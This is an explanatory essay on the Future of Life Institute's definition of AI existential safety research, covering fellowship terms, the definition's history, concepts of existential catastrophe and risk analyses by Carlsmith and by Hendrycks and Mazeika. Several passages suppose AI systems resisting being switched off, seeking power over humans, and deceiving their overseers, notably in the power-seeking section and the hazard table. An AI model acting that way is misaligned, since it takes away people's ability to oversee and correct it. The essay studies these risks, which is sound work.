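# The Future of Life Institute's definition of AI existential safety research

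## The fellowships and the text of the definition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on the benefits and risks of powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021 it has paid PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to work on "AI existential safety", which means keeping AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. The fellowships go only to people who do this research, so FLI had to define which research counts. The definition is about a page long, and its core wording has hardly changed since the first call for applications.

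Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, recalled on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the institute started out mainly as an academic group and in 2015 funded the first grants for technical AI safety research. Its criteria were much broader then. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) opened the grants to any project that made AI "more robust and/or beneficial", including work on labour-market forecasting and liability law, and FLI expected only about half the money to go to computer science. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) narrowed the field to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Applicants with other topics had to show that their work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards making AGI safe and beneficial. Neither call used existential catastrophe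 as the criterion for eligibility, but in both FLI excluded work that only made AI more capable, as it did again in 2021.

### The programme of 2021

On 2 July 2021, the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced a multi-year programme of $25 million in grants for reducing existential risk. The money came from Vitalik Buterin, best known as a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the Shiba Inu community, a loose network of people who promote a cryptocurrency token of that name.

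AI was one of several concerns in the announcement by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which set out four areas: reducing existential risk directly (for example, by making powerful AI serve humanity's interests), avoiding events that wreck international cooperation (such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics), building up such cooperation, and developing shared positive visions of the long-term future. FLI planned "Shiba Inu Grants" for projects and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" to bring people into the four areas. It was then considering high-school summer programmes, college internships, and support for graduates and postdocs. It named computer science, behavioural science, and policy and governance as the fields for academic grants and fellowships.

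The fellowships that opened in September 2021 were narrower than the original plan, which had covered three fields, including governance. One was for PhD students and one for postdocs, both in AI existential safety. FLI's grants page now describes them as fellowships in "Technical AI Existential Safety". In 2024 FLI launched a separate PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance, but it never rewrote the definition to make more room for governance.

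Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan ran the first round of fellowships. They explained the programme on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast on 18 October 2021, alongside FLI's president, Max Tegmark. FLI introduced Berman and Filan there as "our grants team" (Future of Life Institute, 2021). Filan also hosts AXRP, which released his interview with Aguirre in February 2025. FLI has not named an author for the definition, and their presenting the programme is no evidence that Berman, Filan or Tegmark wrote it.

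### What the fellowships pay and what they require

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) covers a PhD fellow's tuition and fees for five years, with an extension possible, and pays a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. Fellows also receive a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing. Shortlisted applicants can reclaim the application fees for up to five PhD programmes, whether or not they win. Postdoctoral fellows receive a stipend of $80,000 and the same research fund, according to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. Their funding lasts three years, and FLI renews it annually if the fellow's progress report is satisfactory (*FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, 2022). Elsewhere, FLI adjusts the amounts to local conditions.

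The stipends have stayed at these figures since the first round. The terms of the research fund are less clear. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, described the $10,000 as a yearly sum when it advertised the fellowships in September 2021, but FLI's own pages have only the phrase "a $10,000 fund".

A postdoc applicant must first find a mentor, normally a professor at the host university, who commits in writing to support the applicant's AI existential safety research. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, written by fellows advertising that year's round, quotes the rules in full, including the mentor's promise to provide an office and welcome the applicant into the local research community. A PhD student's adviser must confirm support for the student's work on AI existential safety, and a student with several advisers needs a confirmation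 from each. If the student changes advisers, FLI requires a new confirmation before it continues paying. First-year students need only one willing professor, because some departments rotate them among professors before they settle with an adviser.

The definition therefore also binds the applicant's supervisor. A professor must agree to supervise research under the name "AI existential safety", even if they have never used the phrase. That agreement must last as long as the fellowship, because the fellow sends FLI a progress report of about a page every summer to show continued eligibility. In 2021 FLI also began a public list of researchers in the area, its AI Existential Safety Community, which professors and younger researchers could apply to join.

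Granted AI, a commercial grants database, reproduced the call for the PhD round that closed in November 2025. In it, FLI asked applicants for a research statement of up to three pages, with a technical specification of the proposed work and a discussion of why it would reduce the existential risk of advanced AI. Applicants therefore had to make this argument even if they chose a topic from the examples in the definition. Students already enrolled in a PhD also had to explain why no existing funding allowed them to do this work, and how the fellowship would let them continue it or switch to it.

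FLI worried about relabelled research from the beginning. In the questions and answers for its 2015 competition, *An International Request for Proposals*, it warned against "fishing for money", meaning recasting an existing research programme to look like a fit. It said it would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded them by mistake. The fellowship rules address the same problem by excluding students whose current funding already allows them to do the work. In later rounds FLI also required a pledge about taking jobs at certain AI companies after the fellowship.

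### The structure of the definition

The fullest early copy of the definition is a March 2023 PDF, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*. The definition has two parts, and research that fits either one counts as AI existential safety research.

The first part of the definition covers research on "the most probable ways" AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on which types of research could minimize that risk. FLI gives two examples. A researcher might list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce existential risk from AI, or argue that an existing list is misguided. A researcher might also specify properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe markedly more or less likely, and provide ways to measure them.

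Under the second part FLI places technical research that could, if successful, help bring the existential risk from "highly impactful AI technology" down to "extremely low levels". Here there are five examples:

- interpretability and verification of machine learning systems (working out what happens inside a system, and proving that it has certain properties), so far as this helps predict whether its behaviour in new situations could be catastrophic;
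- ensuring that AI systems do not have objectives that reward dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing resources;
- mathematical formalisms for analysing advanced AI, so far as the analysis helps to predict and mitigate existential catastrophes;
- protecting advanced AI technology against cyberattack;
- solving problems that research under the first part has identified as important, or building benchmarks that make it easier for others to work on them.

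The last example connects the two parts. Once someone argues under the first part that a problem matters for existential risk, solving it becomes eligible under the second. The list of topics can therefore grow without FLI amending the text, which may be one reason FLI has amended it so little.

After the examples, the definition excludes two kinds of work by default. FLI does not "automatically" count work to mitigate non-existential catastrophes, such as collisions between autonomous vehicles or racial discrimination by systems that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. It also does not automatically count work that makes AI systems more competent in general, such as better generative modelling. Either kind of work qualifies if researchers carry it out as part of a "coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimize existential risk, so an applicant can rebut either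 exclusion.

### The text from 2021 to 2026

FLI did not coin the phrase "AI existential safety". Before the fellowships existed, it had devoted a podcast episode, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, to a paper by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on research for "human existential safety". Another essay, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defines the term as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least comparable to extinction "in terms of their moral significance". A funder using that definition would still have to work out which projects serve the goal, whereas FLI's text names kinds of research and gives examples of each. FLI's text cites no predecessor, and a shared phrase is weak evidence that FLI borrowed from one.

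From the start, FLI kept a separate page for the definition. *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement*, published by CHAI at Berkeley on 23 September 2021, described the subject as "essentially, things that are aimed at reducing existential risk from AI" and referred readers to FLI's grants site for a "more precise specification". The definition's two main clauses were circulating that autumn in the words FLI still uses. The first concerns the most probable ways to catastrophe, and the second concerns technical research that could reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". The short version in the calls lacked only the parentheses that explain "existential catastrophe" and "existential risk". It is less certain whether the first definition page already had the examples, the exclusions and the exception. CHAI's remark suggests that applicants would find more there than a one-sentence formula,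 but the earliest dated copy of the complete text is the PDF of March 2023.

Chen and Jin, two fellows of the 2022 class, repeated both clauses word for word when they advertised the next round in October 2022. Gilgallon (2021) paraphrased them in the *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, describing the fellowships as supporting research that analyses how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and research "that serves to reduce this risk". This paraphrase drops the limits that the analysis must cover the most probable ways to catastrophe, that the research on reducing risk must be technical, and that the risk must be reduced by more than an arbitrary amount. Harvard's funding notice for postdocs, *Future of Life Institute*, includes both clauses in full but omits the exclusions and the exception. Someone who read only the newsletter or the Harvard notice would have thought the fellowships were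 open to more than they were.

There are few differences between the PDF and the 2026 fellowship pages. The PDF said the term "refers to" certain research, while the pages open with "FLI defines AI existential safety research as", which presents the definition more plainly as FLI's own. FLI also changed the numbered list to bullets, so the fifth technical example mentions a "point 1" that no longer has a number.

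The one substantive change is a sentence FLI has added after the exclusion of non-existential catastrophes, which calls this kind of work valuable and "simply outside the scope of this fellowship". A researcher on algorithmic discrimination could have read the 2023 text as a judgement on the worth of the field. The addition makes that reading hard to sustain, because it presents the exclusion as a limit on what this fellowship funds. FLI offers no similar praise for the other excluded category, work that makes AI systems more competent. Read alone, the added sentence is also stricter than the text around it, since the coherent-plan exception still admits some work on non-existential catastrophes.

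FLI has not dated the addition. The sentence is absent from the March 2023 PDF but appears in the copy of the PhD call that Granted AI was showing in May 2026, so FLI added it between those dates. The rest of that copy is the text for the round that closed on 21 November 2025, so applicants in that round probably read the sentence. But FLI could have edited the page after the deadline, and Granted AI warns that its listing may be out of date.

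### The suspension of 2026

The PhD round of November 2025 and a postdoctoral round with a deadline of 5 January 2026 were the last before FLI paused the program. By 1 August 2026, FLI had posted a notice on its overview page, *Fellowships*, that it would accept no applications that autumn. It said it was "taking a pause to reflect on the program" and reassess its direction, and that it had no timeline to share. The pause covers the US-China governance fellowship as well as the two in AI existential safety. Granted AI's copy from May has no such notice, which suggests FLI announced the pause in early summer, though the database condenses its sources and may have omitted the notice.

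FLI did not withdraw awards from the round it had already held. On 13 August, its list of PhD fellows ended with the class of 2025. By October, it had added a class of 2026: Joie Zhang at the University of Washington, and Lisa Thiergart and Yawen Duan at Oxford. The notice was still up that month, with no date for a new round. The definition, including the added sentence, appeared below the notice on both the PhD and postdoctoral pages.

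## What counts as an existential catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe, and both parts of the definition depend on this phrase. It covers more than extinction, and applicants need to know how much more. Most of the wording comes from a philosophy paper published almost twenty years before the fellowships.

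### Bostrom's definition and Ord's

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global. Its intensity is endurable if people can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their lives. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

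Bostrom listed AI under several categories in this scheme. A superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) might kill everyone while pursuing a goal that its makers specified carelessly. It might instead take over and pursue its faulty goals in a world that continues but realizes little of its potential.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". Adding "premature" excludes extinction that comes only when the universe runs down, provided humanity has by then realized a reasonably large part of its potential. Adding "desirable" makes explicit that someone has to judge which developments are desirable. Bostrom also sorted existential risks into four classes: humanity might die out, stagnate permanently,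 reach its full technological capability in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects later.

Bostrom emphasized permanence because so many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 more people could live. Lowering the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or a hundred million, lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions.

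In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Read literally, destroying potential is a stricter condition than drastically curtailing it, so FLI's wording, which follows Bostrom's, may cover slightly more outcomes.

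FLI replaced "Earth-originating intelligent life" in Bostrom's sentence with "humanity". It also made extinction an example of curtailed potential, whereas Bostrom had made it an alternative. Gilgallon's July 2021 newsletter still presented extinction and curtailed potential as alternatives, and it described existential risks as "events", which blurs the distinction FLI's definition makes between a catastrophe and the risk of one.

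Daniel Filan, who helped run the first fellowship round, uses almost the same phrase on the website of his podcast AXRP, where he describes an existential catastrophe as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". The podcast started in December 2020, before the fellowships, but the page mentions staff changes from October 2024, so its text may be later than FLI's. The phrase was also in wide use, and Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* had it in October 2021. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that Filan wrote FLI's definition.

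### Permanently

If an AI-related disaster killed a billion people, about one person in eight, and civilization recovered over the following century, it would not be an existential catastrophe by the reasoning Ord applies to the Black Death. That is the closest historical comparison, killing between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast about *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that the Black Death posed no existential risk because even the loss of a third of Europe's people did not cause civilization to collapse.

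*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential catastrophe "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since mass suffering across the planet can fall below it. Bostrom had anticipated part of this complaint. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and he classed even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as horrible but endurable. His answer defends the label but does not settle how much money or attention endurable disasters should get.

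Humanity might not recover from a collapse. Bostrom pointed out that the survivors might lack the easily extracted resources on which earlier societies built their economies. An applicant studying how AI could cause mass deaths could therefore argue that the deaths might lead to a permanent loss, but would have to explain why humanity would fail to recover.

Human extinction clearly counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom thought it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the time the Earth has left. Even if one did, it might lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

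The harder question about extinction is who belongs to "humanity". Bostrom (2013) used the word for all Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants of another species could still carry humanity's potential forward. Ord spoke on the podcast of "humanity or our rightful heirs", and allowed that the heirs might be artificial intelligences. In a passage that the research group Convergence Analysis quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he also said that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. FLI gives "human extinction" as its example and makes no exception for heirs. If worthy machines replaced every human being, Bostrom or Ord might consider it a success, but on a plain reading of FLI's text it would be a catastrophe.

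### Drastically

A worldwide dictatorship kept in place by AI would leave people alive, perhaps many of them. Past dictatorships have ended through revolt, defeat in war or the death of the ruler. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes how technology could prevent some of these endings. Advanced surveillance could make a world government stable against insurrection, and a small group in control of the first superintelligence could impose its values on everyone else by choosing the system's goals. If such a regime could never fall, it would meet the "permanently" condition in FLI's definition and match Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. FLI worries about this kind of outcome too, and its *Our Position on AI* (2024) lists the concentration of power among the large-scale risks it opposes.

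Whether the regime satisfies "drastically" depends on how bad it is. A permanent system of terror plainly does. A permanent regime that keeps its subjects healthy and prosperous but forbids dissent is harder to classify, and FLI gives no threshold. Bostrom suggests one for his third class, a future that realizes only "a small part of the value" it could have had. That still leaves a wide range of futures between this threshold and the best possible outcome. In *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill argues that avoiding extinction and takeover by AI is not enough, because a surviving civilization could still fall far short of what is possible. By his reasoning, a future half as good as it could have been would be an enormous loss, but "drastically" probably doesn't cover it.

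### Potential

If the dictatorship had a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling some day, humanity's potential would in one sense survive, because a good future would still be possible. But the value anyone could reasonably expect from the future would have dropped by almost as much as if the regime were certain to last. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats loss of potential and loss of expected value as competing definitions of the term. She also asks whether to judge a catastrophe by the prospects at the time or by how events turn out. On the second approach, a regime that eventually fell would never have been an existential catastrophe. FLI uses the word "potential" without settling either question, but someone deciding on a fellowship cannot wait for the outcome and so in practice has to judge by prospects.

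In the last case, people gradually lose control of their societies without a dictator or a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how a series of ordinary improvements in AI could cause this. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies have needed employees and customers. This dependence gave both some reason to serve people's interests, even where formal controls such as elections were weak, but it shrinks as AI systems take over the work. Changes in the economy, culture and politics also reinforce one another, since those who gain economic power can use it to shape public opinion and the law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they call an existential catastrophe.

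FLI's definition does not rule out a gradual loss of human influence. Its parenthetical explanation sets no minimum speed, although the word "catastrophe" suggests a sudden event. In 2002, Bostrom had counted slow endings as existential risks, using the name "whimpers" for cases in which a civilization gradually but irrevocably loses what it values. He warned that early choices might fix the outcome long before anyone felt its effects. It is harder to establish that a gradual loss of influence would be both drastic and permanent, as FLI's definition requires. People without influence might live comfortably for a long time, and whether their loss is drastic depends on whether humanity's potential includes deciding its own future. Permanence is hard to establish because people could try to reverse the process at many points.

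The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A "decisive" risk comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence that nobody can control. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken economic and political institutions, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Her accumulative scenario ends in a visible disaster, while gradual disempowerment does not have to.

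By Kasirzadeh's argument, research on present-day harms might fit FLI's definition, because some of those harms could be steps towards a permanent collapse. But the first part of the definition covers the "most probable" ways to catastrophe, and it is harder to show that a series of harms is among the most likely ways than to describe how those harms could build up.

### The objection that "potential" depends on contested values

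Judging how much potential humanity has lost requires some view of what a good future would be. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that his first two classes, extinction and stagnation, are matters of fact, but that the other two require a value judgement. People disagree about how many people there should be, how much inequality is tolerable, and whether to change human nature. Bostrom suggested that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe, but someone who wants humanity to stay as it is could consider it a good outcome.

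Even how bad extinction would be depends partly on values. A reviewer of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books found his case for caring about the long-term future incomplete, and noted that Ord admitted he "sometimes took comfort" when younger in the idea that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist still has reason to prevent the deaths of those alive today, but can't use the loss of future generations to argue that extinction would be so much worse than a billion deaths.

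Bostrom replied that people widely agree on some cases. On almost any view, a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with great technology lying unused, has lost most of its potential. He added that people who reject his way of adding up lives may oppose extinction for other reasons, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. His most useful reply is that people who are unsure what makes a future good have reason to preserve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. Preserving potential then means keeping valuable choices open, which doesn't require people to agree in advance on which future to choose.

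This reply works well for extinction and for an inescapable dictatorship, both of which take the choice away. It also strengthens the case for counting gradual disempowerment, where people may keep their comforts but lose the power to change course. It works less well when people disagree about which choices are worth keeping. Someone who thinks humanity should never alter its biology will not accept that closing off that option is a loss.

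### The name "existential safety"

Bostrom used the phrase "existential safety" in passing in 2013 to mean humanity's safety from all existential risks. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, then at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Montreal institute Mila, used it to name a subject within AI research. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, and they examined 29 research directions that might reduce that risk. Their central concept was "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which no group of people could stop. Such a system would not have to be superintelligent, or even match humans in general intelligence. It might, for example, copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for anyone to intervene.

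Critch and Krueger limited "existential" to human extinction. They reasoned that extinction is fairly concrete and that most people agree it is bad, so researchers could work on technical questions without first settling what makes a future disappointing. They left out Bostrom's stagnation and flawed futures for this reason and because they thought most readers would not expect "existential" to cover them. A permanent AI dictatorship is therefore outside their subject unless it leads to extinction, although FLI's definition covers it.

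Slow processes counted as existential catastrophes if they ended in extinction. In one of their scenarios, autonomous companies trade among themselves and no longer need people as workers or customers. Humans lose their bargaining power, and the companies' pollution or use of resources eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger later co-wrote, treats the loss of human influence as a catastrophe whether or not extinction follows.

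Critch and Krueger separated existential safety from AI safety because the AI systems of 2020 could endanger individuals but not, in their view, humanity. Making a self-driving car safer would help with existential safety if the method also worked on much more powerful systems. If it didn't, the method could do harm by giving people false confidence.

Critch developed the distinctions in a post that year, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He thought it helped nobody to use "AI safety" or "alignment" as synonyms for existential safety, as some writers did. As more people worked on AI safety, the term would increasingly suggest the safety of cars and other everyday products. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants, which may not protect humanity when many people with conflicting aims each have an obedient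 system. AI ethics concerns what developers and systems should do, which leads to debate over contentious cases, whereas people with different principles can share the goal of avoiding extinction.

Critch also rated ten research areas, out of 10, on how much contributions to them would help existential safety and on how neglected they were, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had not deferred to other researchers' judgement.

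| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a machine learning system | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Holding the makers and users of AI responsible | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | Combining many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | Preventing unjust treatment of groups | 6 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 |
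| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unintended changes to the surroundings | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of how ideal agents reason and decide | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Several systems learning in a shared environment | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 3 |

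Critch gave robustness a low score because he expected companies to use progress in that area mainly to put more AI products on the market sooner. He scored fairness higher because research that shows companies how to treat people fairly makes it harder for them to dismiss public demands as impossible. He thought computer scientists could do most for existential safety by preparing in this way for what governments and the public would demand of AI over the following decades.

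*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (John Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of AI existential safety, repeats his definition of the field word for word. The Future of Life Institute was also familiar with the distinction between safety and existential safety. The show notes for its podcast with Critch list a segment of about eight minutes on the two.

FLI agrees with Critch and Krueger that existential safety needs its own definition. Its coherent-plan exception also matches their view that work on smaller harms helps if it generalizes. Like them, FLI doesn't require the AI to be as intelligent as a human. It refers only to "highly impactful AI technology".

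The differences affect which research qualifies. In his post, Critch asks whether a risk is comparable to extinction in moral significance, and does not mention permanence. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might judge a billion deaths comparable to extinction even if civilization recovered, but FLI's definition would exclude such a disaster. By default, FLI also excludes work against racial discrimination, although Critch gave fairness research 6 out of 10.

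Critch and Krueger discussed possible harmful side effects for each of their 29 directions, and Critch considered how other people would use the results when he scored the directions. FLI asks what technical research could achieve "if successful", and guards against misuse mainly by excluding work that just makes AI more capable. Critch also thought existential risk was most likely to come from competition among many AI systems and their owners. None of the examples in the second part of FLI's definition mentions such competition, but a researcher working on it could still qualify under the first part.

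## Research on how AI could cause a catastrophe

The first part of the definition covers two questions: how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and which types of research could minimize the risk. The Future of Life Institute's two examples suggest that a project needs to answer only one of them, even though the definition joins them with "and". Listing technical problems worth solving mostly answers the question about research, and specifying dangerous properties of AI systems mostly answers the question about causes.

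The first part of the definition begins with "Research", whereas the second begins with "Technical research". Judging by the wording alone, people outside computer science can therefore qualify under the first part. A philosopher might examine whether an AI system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to resist being switched off. A forecaster might estimate when such a system could exist, and a sociologist might study why a company would release a system its own engineers distrust.

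The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have had computer scientists in mind for its fellowships. When it announced the programme in 2021, FLI said the postdoctoral fellowship would fund "computer science postdocs", and the current page for students is headed "Technical PhD Fellowships". Applicants must also supply a technical specification of their work, which a philosopher may find hard to write. However, the public list of members on FLI's *AI Existential Safety Community* page includes Federico Faroldi, a professor of ethics, law and AI at Pavia, and Michele Neitz of the University of San Francisco's law school. Members receive no stipend, so their inclusion is only modest evidence that FLI would fund similar people.

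### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes in unusual detail one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith was then working on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argues that power helps with almost any goal, so if people build AI systems that plan well but have slightly wrong goals, those systems may try to gain power over humans and keep it.

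Carlsmith considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve. He divided the argument into six steps and estimated how likely each was by 2070 if all the earlier ones held. The last column shows the running product of these estimates.

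| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
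| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5%, and in May 2022 raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Several of these steps depend on people as much as on machines. Carlsmith gave the fourth step 65% partly because companies and states differ widely in how careful they are, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. He would have put the figure higher if he hadn't expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. He pointed out that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and that humanity could suffer that much damage and still regain control. Economists and political scientists could improve such estimates, and that work would be research on how AI could cause a catastrophe.

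Carlsmith acknowledged that his numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so that adding steps tends to lower the result. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gave this check little weight because he had grown used to the longer version.

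Carlsmith set aside the question of what anyone could do to lower the risk, so his report addresses only one of FLI's two questions, but excluding it for that reason would be unreasonable. Other researchers have built on his analysis. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto his premises.

### How probable is "most probable"?

It is harder to tell whether Carlsmith analysed one of "the most probable ways", because he did not compare power-seeking with other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. His 5% estimate leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, and cases in which a system with faulty goals does irreparable harm without seeking power. Ranking power-seeking would also require estimates for the alternatives. Even with those, the ranking might not be stable, because the plausible range for power-seeking is 1% to 40%.

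An applicant is in a worse position than Carlsmith because the applicant has to make the case before doing the research. If a PhD aims to find out how likely some catastrophe is, the student cannot know at the start whether it is among the most probable.

The ranking also depends on how broadly a researcher describes each way AI could cause a catastrophe. Losing control to an AI system is at least as probable as losing control to one that first breaks into a military network, because the second is a case of the first. A researcher can therefore make almost any topic look more probable by describing it more generally. FLI does not say how specific a "way" should be.

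Read strictly, the phrase "most probable ways" excludes work on improbable catastrophes. That would be a strange way to choose research if the aim is to reduce risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends considering a problem's importance together with how neglected it is and how much progress more work would bring. A fellowship might reduce risk more by funding work on an unlikely catastrophe that nobody studies than on a likely one that occupies hundreds of researchers.

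The text supports a looser reading, because neither of FLI's examples repeats the words "most probable". In one, a property of an AI system has to change the probability of catastrophe "significantly", which it could do without being part of the most likely scenario. In the other, solving a listed problem only has to reduce existential risk. CHAI's 2021 summary of the definition for applicants didn't mention probability, though a one-line summary is weak evidence of what FLI meant.

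To find out which ways are most probable, researchers have to examine some that turn out to be improbable. A study that shows a widely feared scenario to be unlikely improves the ranking as much as one that confirms the fear. I would argue on FLI's behalf that the sensible reading of the clause requires applicants to have a reason to think their scenario matters, but not proof that it ranks near the top. A student who already considers a scenario unlikely and only wants to describe it in detail would still have a poor case.

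### Lists of problems and their critics

Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide fits FLI's first example, a list of technical problems worth solving, almost exactly. They describe eight hazards and twelve research problems, and match the problems to the hazards.

| Hazard | What could happen | Research that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | People use AI to cause mass destruction | Cyberdefence, better decisions by leaders, cooperation among AI systems, detecting anomalies |
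| Enfeeblement | People hand over so much that they can no longer govern themselves | Clarifying values, moral decision-making, making AI averse to power |
| Eroded epistemics | Persuasive AI and misinformation damage collective reasoning | Honest AI, better decisions by leaders |
| Proxy misspecification | AI pursues a measurable goal that differs from what people value | Resistance to manipulation, detecting anomalies, moral decision-making, clarifying values |
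| Value lock-in | One group's values become permanent | Moral decision-making, clarifying values, better estimates of uncertainty, cooperation |
| Emergent functionality | A system develops abilities or goals that nobody expected | Detecting anomalies, transparency |
| Deception | A system misleads the people overseeing it | Honest AI, detecting anomalies, finding hidden behaviours, cooperation |
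| Power-seeking | A system gains power because power helps with its goals | Making AI averse to power, cooperation |

The guide calls these hazards "speculative", does not rank them by probability, and says that existential risk from AI is "often thought low probability". It does almost exactly what the first example describes, yet it would not qualify if FLI required proof that a scenario was among the most probable. That is a good reason to prefer the looser reading.

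The guide includes a 15-question "X-Risk Sheet" for researchers to complete about their own papers. They have to name the hazards the work addresses, describe a future scenario in which the work could help, and suggest how it might do harm by speeding up AI progress. The sheet has no question about how likely the scenario is. The guide gives ten of its twelve problems the highest score for importance, so the scores don't rank those ten against each other.

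Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that researchers should have to trace a direct path from their work to a particular failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, including commercial pressure, weak safety culture and understaffed safety teams. Someone who studies how AI companies handle warnings from their own staff could use this argument to qualify under the first part, although the work might not prevent any one kind of accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide does not cover policy work, however.

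FLI's first example also covers researchers who argue that existing lists of problems are misguided. Such disagreements are common. Critch had rated research on coping with unfamiliar conditions among the least helpful, while Hendrycks and Mazeika gave their top importance rating to a related problem, making systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. They were closer to Critch on preference learning, which he had rated as low as research on unfamiliar conditions. They warned that training AI on what users prefer can simply make it more capable, because users prefer smarter systems. FLI could fund people on both sides of these disputes without deciding who was right.

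It is harder to say whether the definition covers a paper concluding that existential risk from AI is negligible. A sceptic might accept four of Carlsmith's estimates but put the third and fifth steps at 1% each, which would lower the product to about one in 31,000. The sceptic's paper would analyse the same scenario by the same method, so it would be odd to count only Carlsmith's report as AI existential safety research. The words "most probable" in the definition don't exclude the sceptic's paper either, because some ways to catastrophe are likelier than others even if all are very unlikely.

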